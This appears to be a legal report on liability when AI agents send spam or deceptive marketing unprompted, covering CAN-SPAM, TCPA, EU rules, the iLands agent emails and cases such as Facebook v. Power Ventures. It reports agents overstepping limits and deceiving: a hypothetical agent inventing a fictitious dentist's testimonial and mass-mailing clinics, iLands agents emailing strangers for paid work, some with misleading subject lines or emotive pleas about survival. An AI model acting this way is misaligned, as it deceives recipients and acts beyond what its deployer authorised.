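# Who is liable when an AI agent sends spam or deceptive marketing on its own

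## The parties, the four bodies of law and the question of attribution

AI agents can now send marketing that breaks the rules on spam or deception even though no person wrote, approved or asked for the message. The law in the United States and Europe has not settled which person or company is then liable. An AI agent here is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps, such as finding an address and sending an email, without anyone approving each one. A commercial message is one whose main purpose is to advertise or promote a product or service. Businesses already use agents for sales work. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) lists managing entire sales pipelines among their uses, and the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes marketing agents that draw on customer databases and determine when and how to trigger an email. Some agents have gone further, such as those of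 iLands, which emailed strangers to ask for paid work. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on exactly this kind of case, so most answers have to come from laws written with human senders in mind.

Suppose a small company in Ohio sells appointment-scheduling software to dental clinics. The owner subscribes to an agent service, connects the company's email account and a payment card, and types "find customers". Overnight the agent collects the addresses of 1,000 clinics from the web, most of them in the United States and a few dozen in Ireland and Germany. It writes a sales email around a testimonial from a fictitious Denver dentist who cut missed appointments by 40%, and sends it to all 1,000. The subject line repeats the 40% claim, and the email has no postal address or unsubscribe link. The owner learns of this the next morning from an angry reply.

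The scheduling company is the deployer. It set the goal and supplied the logins that let the agent send mail or spend money in the company's name. It also chose how much to delegate, since some agents need a user's confirmation before they act and others run freely once configured. The developer is the company that built the AI model, or the writing or agent software around it. How the developer trains and tests its product, and what instructions it builds in, largely determine whether an agent with a vague sales goal will invent a satisfied customer.

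Two kinds of platform are also involved. A hosting platform runs the agent on its servers and typically controls which tools the agent can use, what records it leaves and when it stops. A carrier, here the email provider, delivers the messages to the clinics and can limit how many an account sends in an hour, filter them or close the account. One company may be developer, host and carrier at once, or several may share what looks like one role. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes supply chains in which separate firms, sometimes in different countries, prepare the data, train the model, adapt it to a task, build the surrounding software and sell the result.

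### Four bodies of law

In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 governs commercial email. The Act, published in the United States Code as *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022), does not require a recipient's consent before the first email. It forbids anyone to "initiate" a commercial email that has false sender information or a misleading subject line, or that lacks a working way to opt out, a notice that it is an advertisement or a postal address. It also forbids further emails once a recipient has opted out. Only some of these duties depend on what the defendant knew. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces the Act along with other federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet access providers. The FTC warns in its guide for businesses that the Act has no exception for business-to-business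 email, so it covers the clinics, but they cannot sue under it.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991 covers calls. Under the United States Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, a caller generally needs prior express consent to phone a mobile number with an automatic dialler or an artificial or prerecorded voice. A separate part of the Act protects people whose numbers are on a do-not-call list. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, can impose penalties, and recipients can sue. A recipient of an unlawful artificial-voice call need not prove intent to recover basic damages, but a willful or knowing violation can raise the damages to as much as three times that amount.

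The main European rule on direct marketing by email is Article 13 of the European Union's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002). As amended in 2009, it permits such marketing only to subscribers or users who have agreed beforehand. Better Regulation's *Article 13 Unsolicited communications* (2009) includes the main exception, for a business that obtained the address from its own customer during a sale. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies whenever the address counts as personal data. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use the data, and its *Article 21 Right to object* lets people object to direct marketing at any time. National authorities enforce both sets of rules. To impose a GDPR fine, they must show intent or negligence, as the EU's Court of Justice held in its *Deutsche Wohnen* judgment of December 2023.

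The fourth body of law is the ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, in the US chiefly Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. It applies to any medium, and it is the federal rule that most directly applies to the imaginary dentist, because CAN-SPAM regulates an email's sender information, subject line and required notices far more than the truth of its sales pitch. According to Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), a law firm's handbook, an email's overall impression must not mislead, and the advertiser must have evidence for its claims. The FTC enforces Section 5, and private parties cannot sue under it, although many states have similar statutes that allow private suits. A claim is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable reader about something material, even if the advertiser did not intend to deceive.

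### How liability attaches, and what it costs

Direct liability is liability for one's own act, and vicarious liability is liability for what someone else did on one's behalf. The standard example of vicarious liability is an employer who is liable for an employee's careless driving on the job. CAN-SPAM partly removes this distinction by defining "initiate" to include procuring an email as well as originating or transmitting it. Procuring means intentionally paying or inducing "another person" to initiate the email on one's behalf. A company that hires a marketing agency to send its emails has therefore initiated those emails itself. The FTC tells businesses that they cannot contract this responsibility away, and that it may pursue both the company whose product the email promotes and the company that sent it. The TCPA also uses the verb "initiate", but its list of definitions does not include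 the word.

Liability is strict if the claimant does not have to prove intent, knowledge or carelessness, and fault-based if the claimant must prove one of them. In the example, omitting the postal address breaks a CAN-SPAM duty that has no mental element. But a person who initiates an email with a misleading subject line breaks the Act only with actual knowledge that it would probably mislead, or with knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". What a claimant must prove also depends on who is suing and what they want. If the FTC wants only an order to stop, it does not have to prove knowledge even for the subject line. Under a separate provision of the United States Code, a state attorney general who wants money must prove knowledge even for the postal address.

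A private right of action lets an affected person sue without waiting for a regulator. It matters most when combined with statutory damages, sums that a statute fixes in advance so that the claimant need not prove any loss. The TCPA provides both. If the agent had phoned 1,000 mobile numbers with a synthetic voice and no consent, the people it called could claim $500 each, or $500,000 in total, and up to $1.5 million if a court found the violations willful or knowing.

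Under CAN-SPAM, only public enforcers and internet providers can claim those sums. A state can claim up to $250 for each unlawful email to its residents, so 100 emails to Ohio clinics would expose the sender to $25,000. An access provider can claim up to $25 per email for faults like a missing opt-out link, if the faults form a pattern or practice. The federal civil penalty is up to $53,088 per email, or a maximum of about $53 million for all 1,000. That maximum is a poor guide to what a small first offender would pay.

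The legal effect of taking precautions varies by provision. Under CAN-SPAM, a court may reduce statutory damages if the defendant had commercially reasonable procedures to prevent violations. Reasonable procedures are a complete statutory defence in a private suit over do-not-call violations, but the artificial-voice provisions contain no such defence.

### Why autonomy makes attribution difficult

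All four bodies of law place their duties on persons, including companies, and the agent in the example is not a person. The Law Commission writes that AI systems have no legal personality in England and Wales and that nobody can sue or prosecute them. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and judges, takes the same view of English private law. According to Pinsent Masons, it adds that people and businesses can still be liable for harm linked to their use of AI. Most US lawyers would agree that an AI system is not a legal person. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law on acting through others, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt points out two weaknesses in that passage. It opens with the words "at present", and it relies on a single article while leaving out earlier scholarship on the other side.

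If the agent is an instrument, the scheduling company sent the emails just as it would have with a mail-merge program. This fits traditional bulk email well, since a human chose the list and wrote the text. It fits less well here, where the owner supplied only two words and a password, and the software chose the clinics, made up the dentist and decided to use email.

Vicarious liability is difficult to apply to an AI agent, even if the agent is treated like an employee. Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI* explains that an employer can be vicariously liable only if a human agent or employee is primarily responsible. CAN-SPAM's wording creates a similar problem. The company may well have induced the AI agent to send the emails, but the statute defines procuring as inducing "another person" to do so. Read literally, it leaves only the claim that the company originated or transmitted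 the emails itself. Agency law, the wider body of rules on principals and those who act for them, also presumes one principal and one agent. *AI Agents are not ready* lists this presumption among the obstacles to applying agency law to AI, where several parties hold layers of control.

Proving knowledge is a separate difficulty. The Law Commission considers a similar case in which a company hands all its communications with investors to an AI system. The system learns that false statements about the company's products bring in more investors, and it sends them with no human check. Under section 89 of the UK's Financial Services Act 2012, the crime of misleading investors requires that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. No employee had seen the statements. Recklessness would require that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, which is hard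 to show if the system had performed well in tests. The Commission concludes that possibly nobody would be criminally liable. The owner of the scheduling company is in a similar position over the subject line, except that CAN-SPAM also accepts knowledge implied by the circumstances. A court could infer such knowledge from published warnings that sales agents invent customers, for example, but whether it would do so for an owner who never read the email is undecided.

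Fault-based claims outside the spam statutes also raise the issue of foreseeability. A defendant might argue that an output nobody predicted broke the chain of causation between its conduct and the harm. The Law Commission doubts that this argument goes far in negligence, the general law of carelessness, because even a small risk can be foreseeable and the exact way the harm happens does not have to be. It also cautions that a gap in liability is not automatically a defect, since plenty of harm caused by humans goes without a remedy.

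None of this requires deciding whether software could ever be a legal person. The legal scholars Gervais and Nay, whose work Jones Walker summarises, argue that the law can attribute an AI system's conduct to someone without giving the system any legal status. Scholars have proposed several tests for doing so. The remaining question is which party the conduct should be attributed to.

### Three candidates

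The first candidate is the deployer, the scheduling company. It wanted customers, connected the account and stood to profit, and CAN-SPAM defines a "sender" as a person who initiates an email that promotes their own product. If the owner discovers the fake testimonial and still signs up the clinics that replied, a claimant could also invoke ratification, under which a principal who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* expects US courts to focus on what the deployer authorised, whether by explicit command, through its settings or by repeatedly allowing similar actions. In the company's favour, it never asked the agent to lie and had no practical way to inspect how the model would go about finding customers.

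A case against the developer starts from that last point. The developer could test for invented testimonials before release, train the model not to produce them or require a human's approval before any mass email. Frankfurt Kurnit sees room for product liability claims, on the theory that an agent without adequate guardrails is defective in design or that its maker failed to warn about known limitations. The firm also points to *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed against a vendor of AI tools for screening job applicants, on the theory that the vendor had acted as the employers' agent. That case concerns hiring, and a decision to let claims proceed is not a finding of liability. The developer can answer that it had never heard of the scheduling company, gave the agent no goal and gained nothing from these emails. Treating the developer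 as the initiator of every message its customers' agents send would also stretch the meaning of "initiator" considerably.

Platforms can stop a mass mailing most quickly, because a sending limit or a suspended account works regardless of why the agent is sending. But CAN-SPAM exempts "routine conveyance", the automatic transmission or storage of an email for which "another person" has identified the recipients or supplied the addresses. An ordinary email provider that relays a customer's newsletter easily qualifies. It is less clear whether a company that hosts the agent does, since the agent on its servers picked the 1,000 clinics. The exemption would seem to depend on whether the agent's choice counts as the deployer's. A platform that helps to select addresses can also be liable under the Act's harvesting rule if the resulting email is unlawful and the platform knew, or circumstances implied,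 that software had gathered the addresses from a website whose posted notice ruled out transferring them.

A court can hold more than one of the three liable. Under CAN-SPAM, more than one person can have initiated the same email, and the Law Commission likewise says that some or all of the companies in a supply chain might be liable for an AI system's output. The companies can agree who will bear the cost, for instance through a clause that makes the agent's vendor reimburse the deployer. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that such a clause does not bind consumers or regulators.

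## AI agents that emailed strangers for paid work: iLands and the CAN-SPAM Act

In August and September 2026, AI agents on a service named iLands sent unsolicited sales emails to journalists, academics and software founders. These emails are the closest real counterpart to the scheduling company's mailing. No lawsuit, regulator's complaint or announced investigation appears to have followed by early December 2026. How the CAN-SPAM Act applies to the emails must therefore be inferred from the statute's text, press reports and the few emails that recipients published.

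PawLogic, a start-up founded by Kaixin Tang, launched iLands in late July. A user creates an agent in a phone app, gives it a name and profile, and can set it a task. The agent then acts with little further prompting. It has a lasting memory and a balance of tokens, the service's internal currency, which it spends whenever it reasons, writes or uses a tool. An agent that runs out of tokens goes dormant but keeps its records and assets, according to PawLogic's press release *iLands launches* (2026).

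Tang wrote on X that iLands had more than 27,000 agents and that 1,000 tokens paid for roughly $1 of computing. A new agent started with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spent about 230 a day on average, so it needed income after 13 to 43 days. Tang counted 173 dormant agents, under 1% of the total, and described dormancy as recoverable.

Some emails sounded more desperate for money. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, quotes an agent named Yun that had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 and called looking for work "a survival mechanic for me". Its profile picture showed what looked like a preteen child. At the average rate of spending, $20 would have kept Yun running for about 87 days.

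Most of the agents offered some kind of research or writing. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists a $20 fact-check and a paid description of whatever exposed surveillance cameras were showing. The writer Ernie Smith received over a dozen pitches in three days, all from the iLands.app domain and most for about $25 (Tedium, *The Worst Spam Emails*, 2026). Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness, counted roughly 40 emails in about a week. Nearly all opened by mentioning his research. Some only asked him questions, but most asked for a donation or offered work for pay.

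Tang apologised to Sebo on X and wrote that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. He added that iLands had added an unsubscribe option and was still working on rate limits and ways to stop several agents from contacting the same person. Koebler confirmed on September 15 that the emails now had an unsubscribe link. *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source* (favour_ilands, 2026) reports that Tang also wrote that autonomy was "no excuse" for burdening other people's inboxes, but the post is a weak source because its author is an iLands agent.

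The claim that no human directed the emails rests on PawLogic's own review, though one agent's public log partly supports it. *An "AI Agent" is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) follows an agent named Valdris, which was selling a fantasy game adventure for 2,500 tokens, or about $2.50. Valdris read one website's rules against AI-written work and did not email the site. Three days later, it looked up contact details for three other outlets. Based on the log, the agent appears to have picked its own recipients. The log does not include what Valdris's user, "Maltrix", originally asked for, but Codega thinks Maltrix probably told the agent to create a product and market it.

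### Which emails were commercial

CAN-SPAM's rules on commercial email depend on a message's primary purpose, not on volume, so a single pitch can break them even if no person decided to send it. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* goes further and argues that email sent without a human decision is almost certainly spam, but that is an industry opinion, not the statutory test.

An FTC regulation explains how to determine an email's primary purpose. An email that contains only advertising is commercial. An email that mixes advertising with other material is commercial if a reasonable recipient would conclude from the subject line that it is an advertisement, or from the body that advertising is its primary purpose. Relevant features of the body include where the advertising appears, how much of the text it takes up and how strongly the design emphasises it.

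In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, Jay describes a pitch from an iLands agent named Razzlo that would almost certainly count as commercial email. It began with a short analysis of the market for Jay's database software, then offered a research brief for a flat $20 within 48 hours. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* reproduces a second iLands email that is slightly harder to classify. Under the subject line "Caveat's real competitor isn't Substack", it criticised how the author was positioning a publishing tool, then offered to write a memo for a fee. The subject line doesn't mark the email as an advertisement, but the free criticism mainly serves to sell the memo, so a court would probably call it commercial too.

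Not all of Sebo's 40 emails would pass the test. A question about whether an AI needs a body promotes nothing. A request for a donation offers no product or service in return, so it probably falls outside the Act as well. Only the offers of paid work clearly fall within it, and Sebo did not count them separately.

Jay's other email came from an agent that said it ran marketing for a company named Organ. The agent asked whether a discount on Jay's website was useful, and signed the email with Organ's web address. Under the Act, a link to a company's website does not by itself make an email commercial if the email's contents or circumstances indicate another main purpose. The circumstances of this email point towards promotion, since the agent described it as part of its marketing job and Jay took it as an offer of marketing help. Identifying the deployer would be easier than for iLands, because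 the agent named the business it worked for.

Agents had already sent unprompted email that wasn't selling anything. In December 2025 the software developer Simon Willison looked into a thank-you message that Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, had received from "Claude Opus 4.5 AI Village". AI Village is a project in which Sage, a non-profit, runs several AI agents for hours a day with a shared goal, which that month was to do random acts of kindness. The agents had access to a Google Workspace account, and no one had told them to use email. Pike was furious. CAN-SPAM would not cover the message because it thanked a stranger and sold nothing. Sage's non-profit status alone would not exempt its email, since the statutory definition of a commercial email has no exception for non-profits.

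In September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two more such emails in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The first came from an agent that said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. It described the security checks that had blocked it, linked to its findings and wrote "No ask". The second reported on sign-up forms that contain traps for bots. Neither offered anything for sale, so both probably fall outside the Act, even though the first agent had been told to make money. If it had charged Schneier $5 for the same findings, the email would have been commercial. When a reader suggested that a person might be posing as an autonomous agent, Schneier replied that this was possible.

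### Who initiated and sent them

LexisNexis' *Complying with the CAN SPAM Act* explains that anyone who initiates a commercial email must meet all of CAN-SPAM's requirements except certain opt-out duties. Those duties fall only on the "sender", the initiator whose own product the email promotes. The sender could be the agent's user, PawLogic or the developer of the underlying model. Whether the software itself could be the sender is a separate question.

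The user is the deployer. Maltrix created Valdris and, if Codega is right, told it to market a product. That supports the view that Maltrix originated the pitch and used Valdris as a tool. The argument is weaker for a user who only invented a character and let it run. It is also not obvious that such a user procured the emails, since the agent is not "another person". Kgomo reports from the iLands FAQ that agents can have their own email addresses and contact people if the relevant capabilities and permissions are enabled. Liability could therefore depend on whether the user switched email on or PawLogic enabled it by default.

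PawLogic would find it harder than an ordinary email provider to deny that it initiated the emails. It built the software around the model, ran the agents and supplied the iLands.app addresses they wrote from. On these facts, it appears to have transmitted, and so initiated, the messages unless the exemption for routine conveyance applies. That exemption requires "another person" to have chosen the recipients or supplied their addresses.

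Tang's statement both helps and hurts PawLogic. The lack of a platform directive helps PawLogic rebut a claim that it ordered the emails. But if there was no human orchestration either, it is hard to name the other person who chose the recipients. PawLogic could reply that an agent's choices legally belong to its user. This might succeed, but it fits poorly with the company's own description of its agents as "making every decision independently".

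A claimant could also argue that PawLogic procured the emails by designing a service in which agents need income. Procuring requires that the emails be sent on PawLogic's behalf. The company does stand to benefit, because agents can spend their earnings on tokens and it plans to train future models on records of what they do. But Tang wrote that PawLogic was covering much of the agents' computing costs itself, and hoping that agents will find work is quite different from asking users to send email. The design argument would be even weaker in a suit by an internet provider, because the Act then also requires that the defendant knew, or consciously avoided knowing, that the other person was engaged in a pattern of violations.

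The sender is hard to identify because a $20 research brief could be either the user's service or PawLogic's. The user created the agent and might eventually profit from it, but PawLogic's software does the work and, according to the company's press release, the payment stays with the agent.

The answer would change what an opt-out request covers. If every user is a separate sender, Sebo could opt out of one agent's emails and still lawfully receive emails from the next. If PawLogic is the sender, one suitably worded request would stop them all. The question matters less in practice now that the new unsubscribe link lets a recipient refuse an individual email or all iLands emails. MultiMail, another host of agent mailboxes, tries to settle the question by contract. Under its *Acceptable Use Policy*, the account holder accepts that it is the CAN-SPAM "sender" of everything its agents send,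 though such a clause does not bind the FTC.

The case against the model developer is the weakest of the three. PawLogic has said that agents on iLands use several model families, without naming them. A claimant could argue that a developer originated a pitch because its model wrote the text and chose the recipient. But the developer did not create the agents' need for income, supply their addresses or send the mail. The published emails do not promote its product either, so it would not be the sender under the Act.

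### What the emails had to contain

CAN-SPAM bans materially false or misleading header information, which includes the originating address and the "from" line. The rule requires knowledge only where someone relays an email through another computer to disguise its origin. A "from" line that accurately identifies any one of the initiators is not misleading. Several iLands agents used human names, such as Leo Ashford, that appear to belong to no real person, and such a name does not accurately identify a user. But a header is materially misleading mainly if it makes the email's initiator harder to identify or reach, and the iLands.app domain led straight to the company. The header claim therefore looks weak if PawLogic counts as an initiator, but stronger if the only initiator is an anonymous user.

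The agent that first wrote to Schneier ran its own mail server and was forbidden to use its operator's identity. If it had been selling something, a recipient would have had no host like PawLogic to contact and no easy way to find the operator.

Unlike the header rule, the rule on misleading subject lines applies only if the sender had actual or implied knowledge that the line would mislead. Many iLands subject lines mentioned an "AI agent". The one sent to Smith read "Your 404 page repeats a myth I busted (receipts inside)". The email did correct an error on his page, so the line was accurate about that, but it concealed a sales pitch. Even if a court found it misleading, the user may never have seen it. Proving what PawLogic knew would be easier for emails sent after recipients began to complain in public.

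The plainest problem under CAN-SPAM is that Razzlo's email, as Jay published it, has no postal address. The email ends with a statement that an AI agent on iLands sent it. CAN-SPAM does not require that disclosure, and the disclosure does not replace the required notice that the email is an advertisement. An explicit $20 offer might be obvious enough to serve as that notice.

The early emails may have partly met the Act's opt-out requirement. The Act accepts a working return address in place of a link, provided the email displays it clearly and explains how to use it to refuse further mail. The agent that wrote to Kgomo gave an address and added that "no is a complete answer", which nearly meets this requirement but does not clearly tell the recipient how to stop future emails. The address must also be able to receive requests for at least 30 days. An agent that began with 3,000 tokens could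 go dormant after 13 days, and no human or AI might then be reading the mailbox when a refusal arrived. The sender would still have to stop within 10 business days.

A court can triple statutory damages for aggravated violations, which include address harvesting. Razzlo found Jay's comment on the discussion site Hacker News, read the product's website and found an email address, which looks like collection by automated means. But this part of the harvesting rule applies only if there was a posted notice against transferring addresses, and Jay mentions none. The rule also covers addresses that software generates by combining names, letters or numbers, but none of the recipients reported this.

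A less familiar rule may fit iLands better. The Act bans using automated means to register multiple email accounts to send unlawful commercial email. PawLogic gave agents their own addresses, possibly thousands. PawLogic could argue that creating mailboxes on its own domain is not "registering" for accounts, and the rule does seem to have been written for mass sign-ups at other companies' services. No court appears to have applied it to a company that hosts AI agents.

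Under a separate rule in the Act, a business is liable for letting others promote it through emails with false headers if it knew or should have known of the promotion, expected to profit and took no reasonable action to prevent the emails or report them to the FTC. Only the FTC can enforce this rule, and a missing postal address does not trigger it, so it adds little to the case against iLands unless the human names made the headers false. A supplier to the promoted business is generally not liable under the rule unless it owns more than half of that business, or actually knows of the emails and expects to profit from them. A model developer selling PawLogic access to its model could invoke that protection, but only against claims under this rule.

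### Who could sue, and for how much

Sebo, Smith and Jay cannot sue under CAN-SPAM because the act does not let recipients sue. The table below shows the maximum amounts if all 40 emails Sebo received had been commercial and unlawful. The last row covers a California statute that applies only to deceptive emails.

| Who claims | Maximum per email | For 40 emails | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
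| Federal government | $53,088 | $2,123,520 | Knowledge that the practice was unlawful |
| State attorney general | $250 | $10,000 | Knowledge; a pattern or practice for missing opt-outs and addresses |
| Internet access provider | $25, or $100 for a false header | $1,000, or $4,000 | Harm to the provider; a pattern or practice unless the header was false |
| Recipient under California law | $1,000 | $40,000 | False header or misleading subject line; email sent from or to California |

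The federal figure is by far the largest, but to collect it the government must prove more than the lack of a postal address in 40 emails. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, it must also show that the defendant knew the practice was unfair or deceptive and prohibited, or that the circumstances implied this knowledge. A marketing company would struggle to claim it didn't know about a law from 2003, though someone who created a character in a phone app might be more convincing. The court must also consider the defendant's culpability, past conduct and ability to pay.

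If 40 different users' agents each sent Sebo one email, each user would be responsible for one email at most, while PawLogic might be responsible for all 40. Dozens of similar omissions across a service could also meet the requirement of a pattern or practice, which a single pitch hardly could. Regulators would therefore probably rather pursue PawLogic than any single user, provided they could show that it initiated the emails.

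Actual penalties are far below the maximum. In 2024 Verkada, a maker of security cameras, agreed to pay $2.95 million, then the FTC's largest CAN-SPAM penalty. The government alleged that the company sent more than 30 million commercial emails over about three years and failed to provide unsubscribe links, honour opt-out requests or include a postal address. The theoretical maximum exceeded $1.5 trillion, but the penalty came to about 10 cents per email. At that rate, Sebo's 40 emails would cost $4. A year earlier, Experian's consumer services business had agreed to pay $650,000 over marketing emails that offered no way to opt out. Foreign regulators have imposed larger sums under stricter laws. Alaa's *Largest Email Marketing Fines on Record* ranks 16 penalties worldwide, including Verkada's and one of A$7.5 million against Australia's Commonwealth Bank.

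FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has indicated that autonomy will not be much of a defence. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that on September 25, 2026, he compared an AI agent to a tool that does what someone told it to do, and said that audit trails show what really happened. The comparison fits Maltrix well if the logs contain an instruction to market a game, but less well if Tang is right that nobody told the agents to email strangers. By then the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR, but it reportedly concerned the security of AI agents and consumer data, not spam.

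### State laws that survive

Recipients may have more success suing under state law. CAN-SPAM overrides state rules that specifically regulate commercial email, except to the extent that they prohibit falsity or deception. It displaced California's ban on most unsolicited commercial email before the ban could have much effect, but California's separate ban on deceptive email survived. That ban covers falsified or misrepresented headers and subject lines likely to mislead, and it lets recipients sue for $1,000 per email. The amount falls to $100 per email, or a total of $4,000 for 40 emails, if the defendant had carefully implemented procedures to prevent violations.

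California's statute also partly avoids the question of who initiated an email, because it applies to those who "advertise" in one. In *Hypertouch v. ValueClick* (2011), the California Court of Appeal held that a company can be liable for advertising in deceptive emails that others sent. A plaintiff would still have to show whether an iLands pitch advertised the user's service or PawLogic's. Sebo works in New York, so the statute would probably cover the emails only if they were sent from California. PawLogic issued its launch announcement from San Francisco, but the emails may have been sent from elsewhere.

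The larger obstacle is proving deception. In *Balsam v. Trancos* (2012), the same court upheld an award of $1,000 for each of seven emails whose domain names neither identified the sender nor allowed a recipient to trace it through a public database. The iLands.app domain, by contrast, identifies the service. Washington has a similar law, which its Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Old Navy* (2025) covers any false or misleading information in a subject line. Federal courts have been less favorable to recipients. In *Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held that CAN-SPAM displaces state claims over header defects that are not materially deceptive. An iLands recipient who can show only a missing postal address or unsubscribe link has no claim under these statutes.

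The CAN-SPAM Act also leaves in place state laws that are not specific to email, including trespass, contract and tort law, as well as state laws on fraud and computer crime. These laws help a recipient who paid for work that never arrived more than one who only received an annoying pitch. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), for instance, the California Supreme Court held that unwanted emails are not a trespass to a company's computers unless they damage the system or impair its operation.

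Email providers have the simplest remedy, since they could block everything from iLands.app without first establishing who initiated it. CAN-SPAM leaves them free to refuse any type of mail they choose, as another part of the United States Code confirms.

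## Whose act is an automated message? Facebook v. Power Ventures and Amazon v. Perplexity

Courts were deciding who sends an automated message long before AI agents existed. Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, come closest to the iLands emails. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* applied CAN-SPAM to promotional emails that a script triggered. *Amazon v. Perplexity* involved an AI agent, but the court applied a hacking law. No court appears to have applied CAN-SPAM to emails sent by an AI agent.

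### Invitations from Facebook's own servers

Power Ventures ran Power.com, a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first 100 people who each brought in 100 new friends. A user who clicked "Yes, I do!" let Power advertise the offer through their Facebook account.

In *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc.* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how Power's script created a Facebook event with Power as the host. If the user had not chosen any guests, the script filled the guest list from the user's friends, then had Facebook invite them. Facebook's servers automatically filled in the header and emailed each guest from an @facebookmail.com address. They sent more than 60,000 of these emails, signed "The Facebook Team".

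Facebook sued because the header named Facebook and not Power. Power argued that it had initiated nothing, since its users had authorised the events and Facebook's servers had sent the mail. The district court held that Power had "originated" the emails by creating the promotion, importing the friends and writing the text, and that Facebook's servers sent them only because Power had designed software to make them do so. The court also found that Power had procured its users' participation with the $100 offer, which it eventually paid to 30 or 40 people. Power's lack of control over the headers did not excuse it for using a system that someone else built and ran. Facebook won $3,031,350 in statutory damages, or $50 for each of 60,627 invitations.

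In *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc.* (2016), the Ninth Circuit reversed that part of the judgment. As Mintz's *Facebook v. Vachani* (2016) explains, the judges treated Power, its users and Facebook as all having initiated the same emails. Naming any one of them was enough, so the "from" line was not misleading and the CAN-SPAM claim failed. Power still lost under federal and California hacking law because it had kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit threw out the damages and told the lower court to reconsider the remedy, according to the court's summary in *Facebook, Inc. v. Vachani* (2016), which is the same case under another name.

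Both courts found that the automated emails had an initiator. More surprisingly, the Ninth Circuit counted Facebook as one. CAN-SPAM exempts routine conveyance, so the court must have thought that generating a form email at a user's request went beyond it. That reading would put companies that host AI agents at risk of liability. But the court identified the initiators only to decide whether the header was false, and nobody was trying to hold Facebook liable. A court might define initiation more narrowly if a company in Facebook's position faced a penalty.

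### Senders a business paid but did not direct

Power wrote the script that caused its emails, but two businesses in cases from 2007 had paid other people to bring in customers and said they never wanted those people to send email. Their position is closer to that of an owner who tells an AI agent to "find customers" and leaves it unsupervised.

Cyberheat ran pornographic websites and had more than 50,000 affiliates, outside promoters who earned a commission for each new subscriber. The government alleged that ten of them had sent 642 sexually explicit emails without the required warnings and had earned $209,120 in commissions within a year. Cyberheat's contract banned mass unsolicited email, but the company had received over 400 complaints, about 300 concerning a single affiliate, and had left several offenders' accounts open.

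In *United States v. Cyberheat, Inc.* (2007), the federal district court in Arizona declined to rule for either side before trial. It rejected strict liability, at least "for now", but held that Cyberheat could be vicariously liable depending on how much it controlled its affiliates and what it knew. The judge relied partly on a special duty of care for companies that distribute sexually explicit material, so the ruling may not extend to ordinary sales email.

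Three months later, in *United States of America v. Impulse Media Group Inc* (2007), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington applied a different test to an almost identical business. The government argued that Impulse Media was liable because it had induced affiliates who then sent unlawful email. Judge Robert Lasnik held that this was not enough, because the Act's definition of "procure" includes the word "intentionally". The government had to prove that Impulse wanted its affiliates to send commercial email, not just refer customers. Impulse could then face an injunction even if it did not know that the emails broke the law. Without that intent, it had no duty to monitor its affiliates.

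The evidence on Impulse's intent was mixed. Its contract banned spam, and it had expelled twelve affiliates for breaking the ban. But it barely screened applicants and gave them promotional material that worked well in emails, so a jury could have found that the ban was a "paper tiger". By March 2008 a jury had unanimously cleared the company, which Chief Marketer's *Stunner* called a stunning defeat for the FTC.

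Cyberheat settled that same month for $413,000, about $643 per email, without admitting liability. *United States of America v. Cyberheat, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, 2008) required anyone sending email on Cyberheat's behalf to submit the text and the list of recipients seven days ahead, and required Cyberheat to review both at least three days before the campaign began. In return, the order narrowed the meaning of "procure" so that Cyberheat would not count as having procured its affiliates' unlawful email if it banned them from sending commercial email and materially complied with its monitoring duties. The order binds only Cyberheat. A similar review would catch most of an AI agent's potential mistakes, but it would also remove much of the reason for using one.

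### An AI assistant on Amazon

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser named Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon.

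Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, and California's equivalent. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until a case is decided. Stays during the appeal kept the injunction from taking effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

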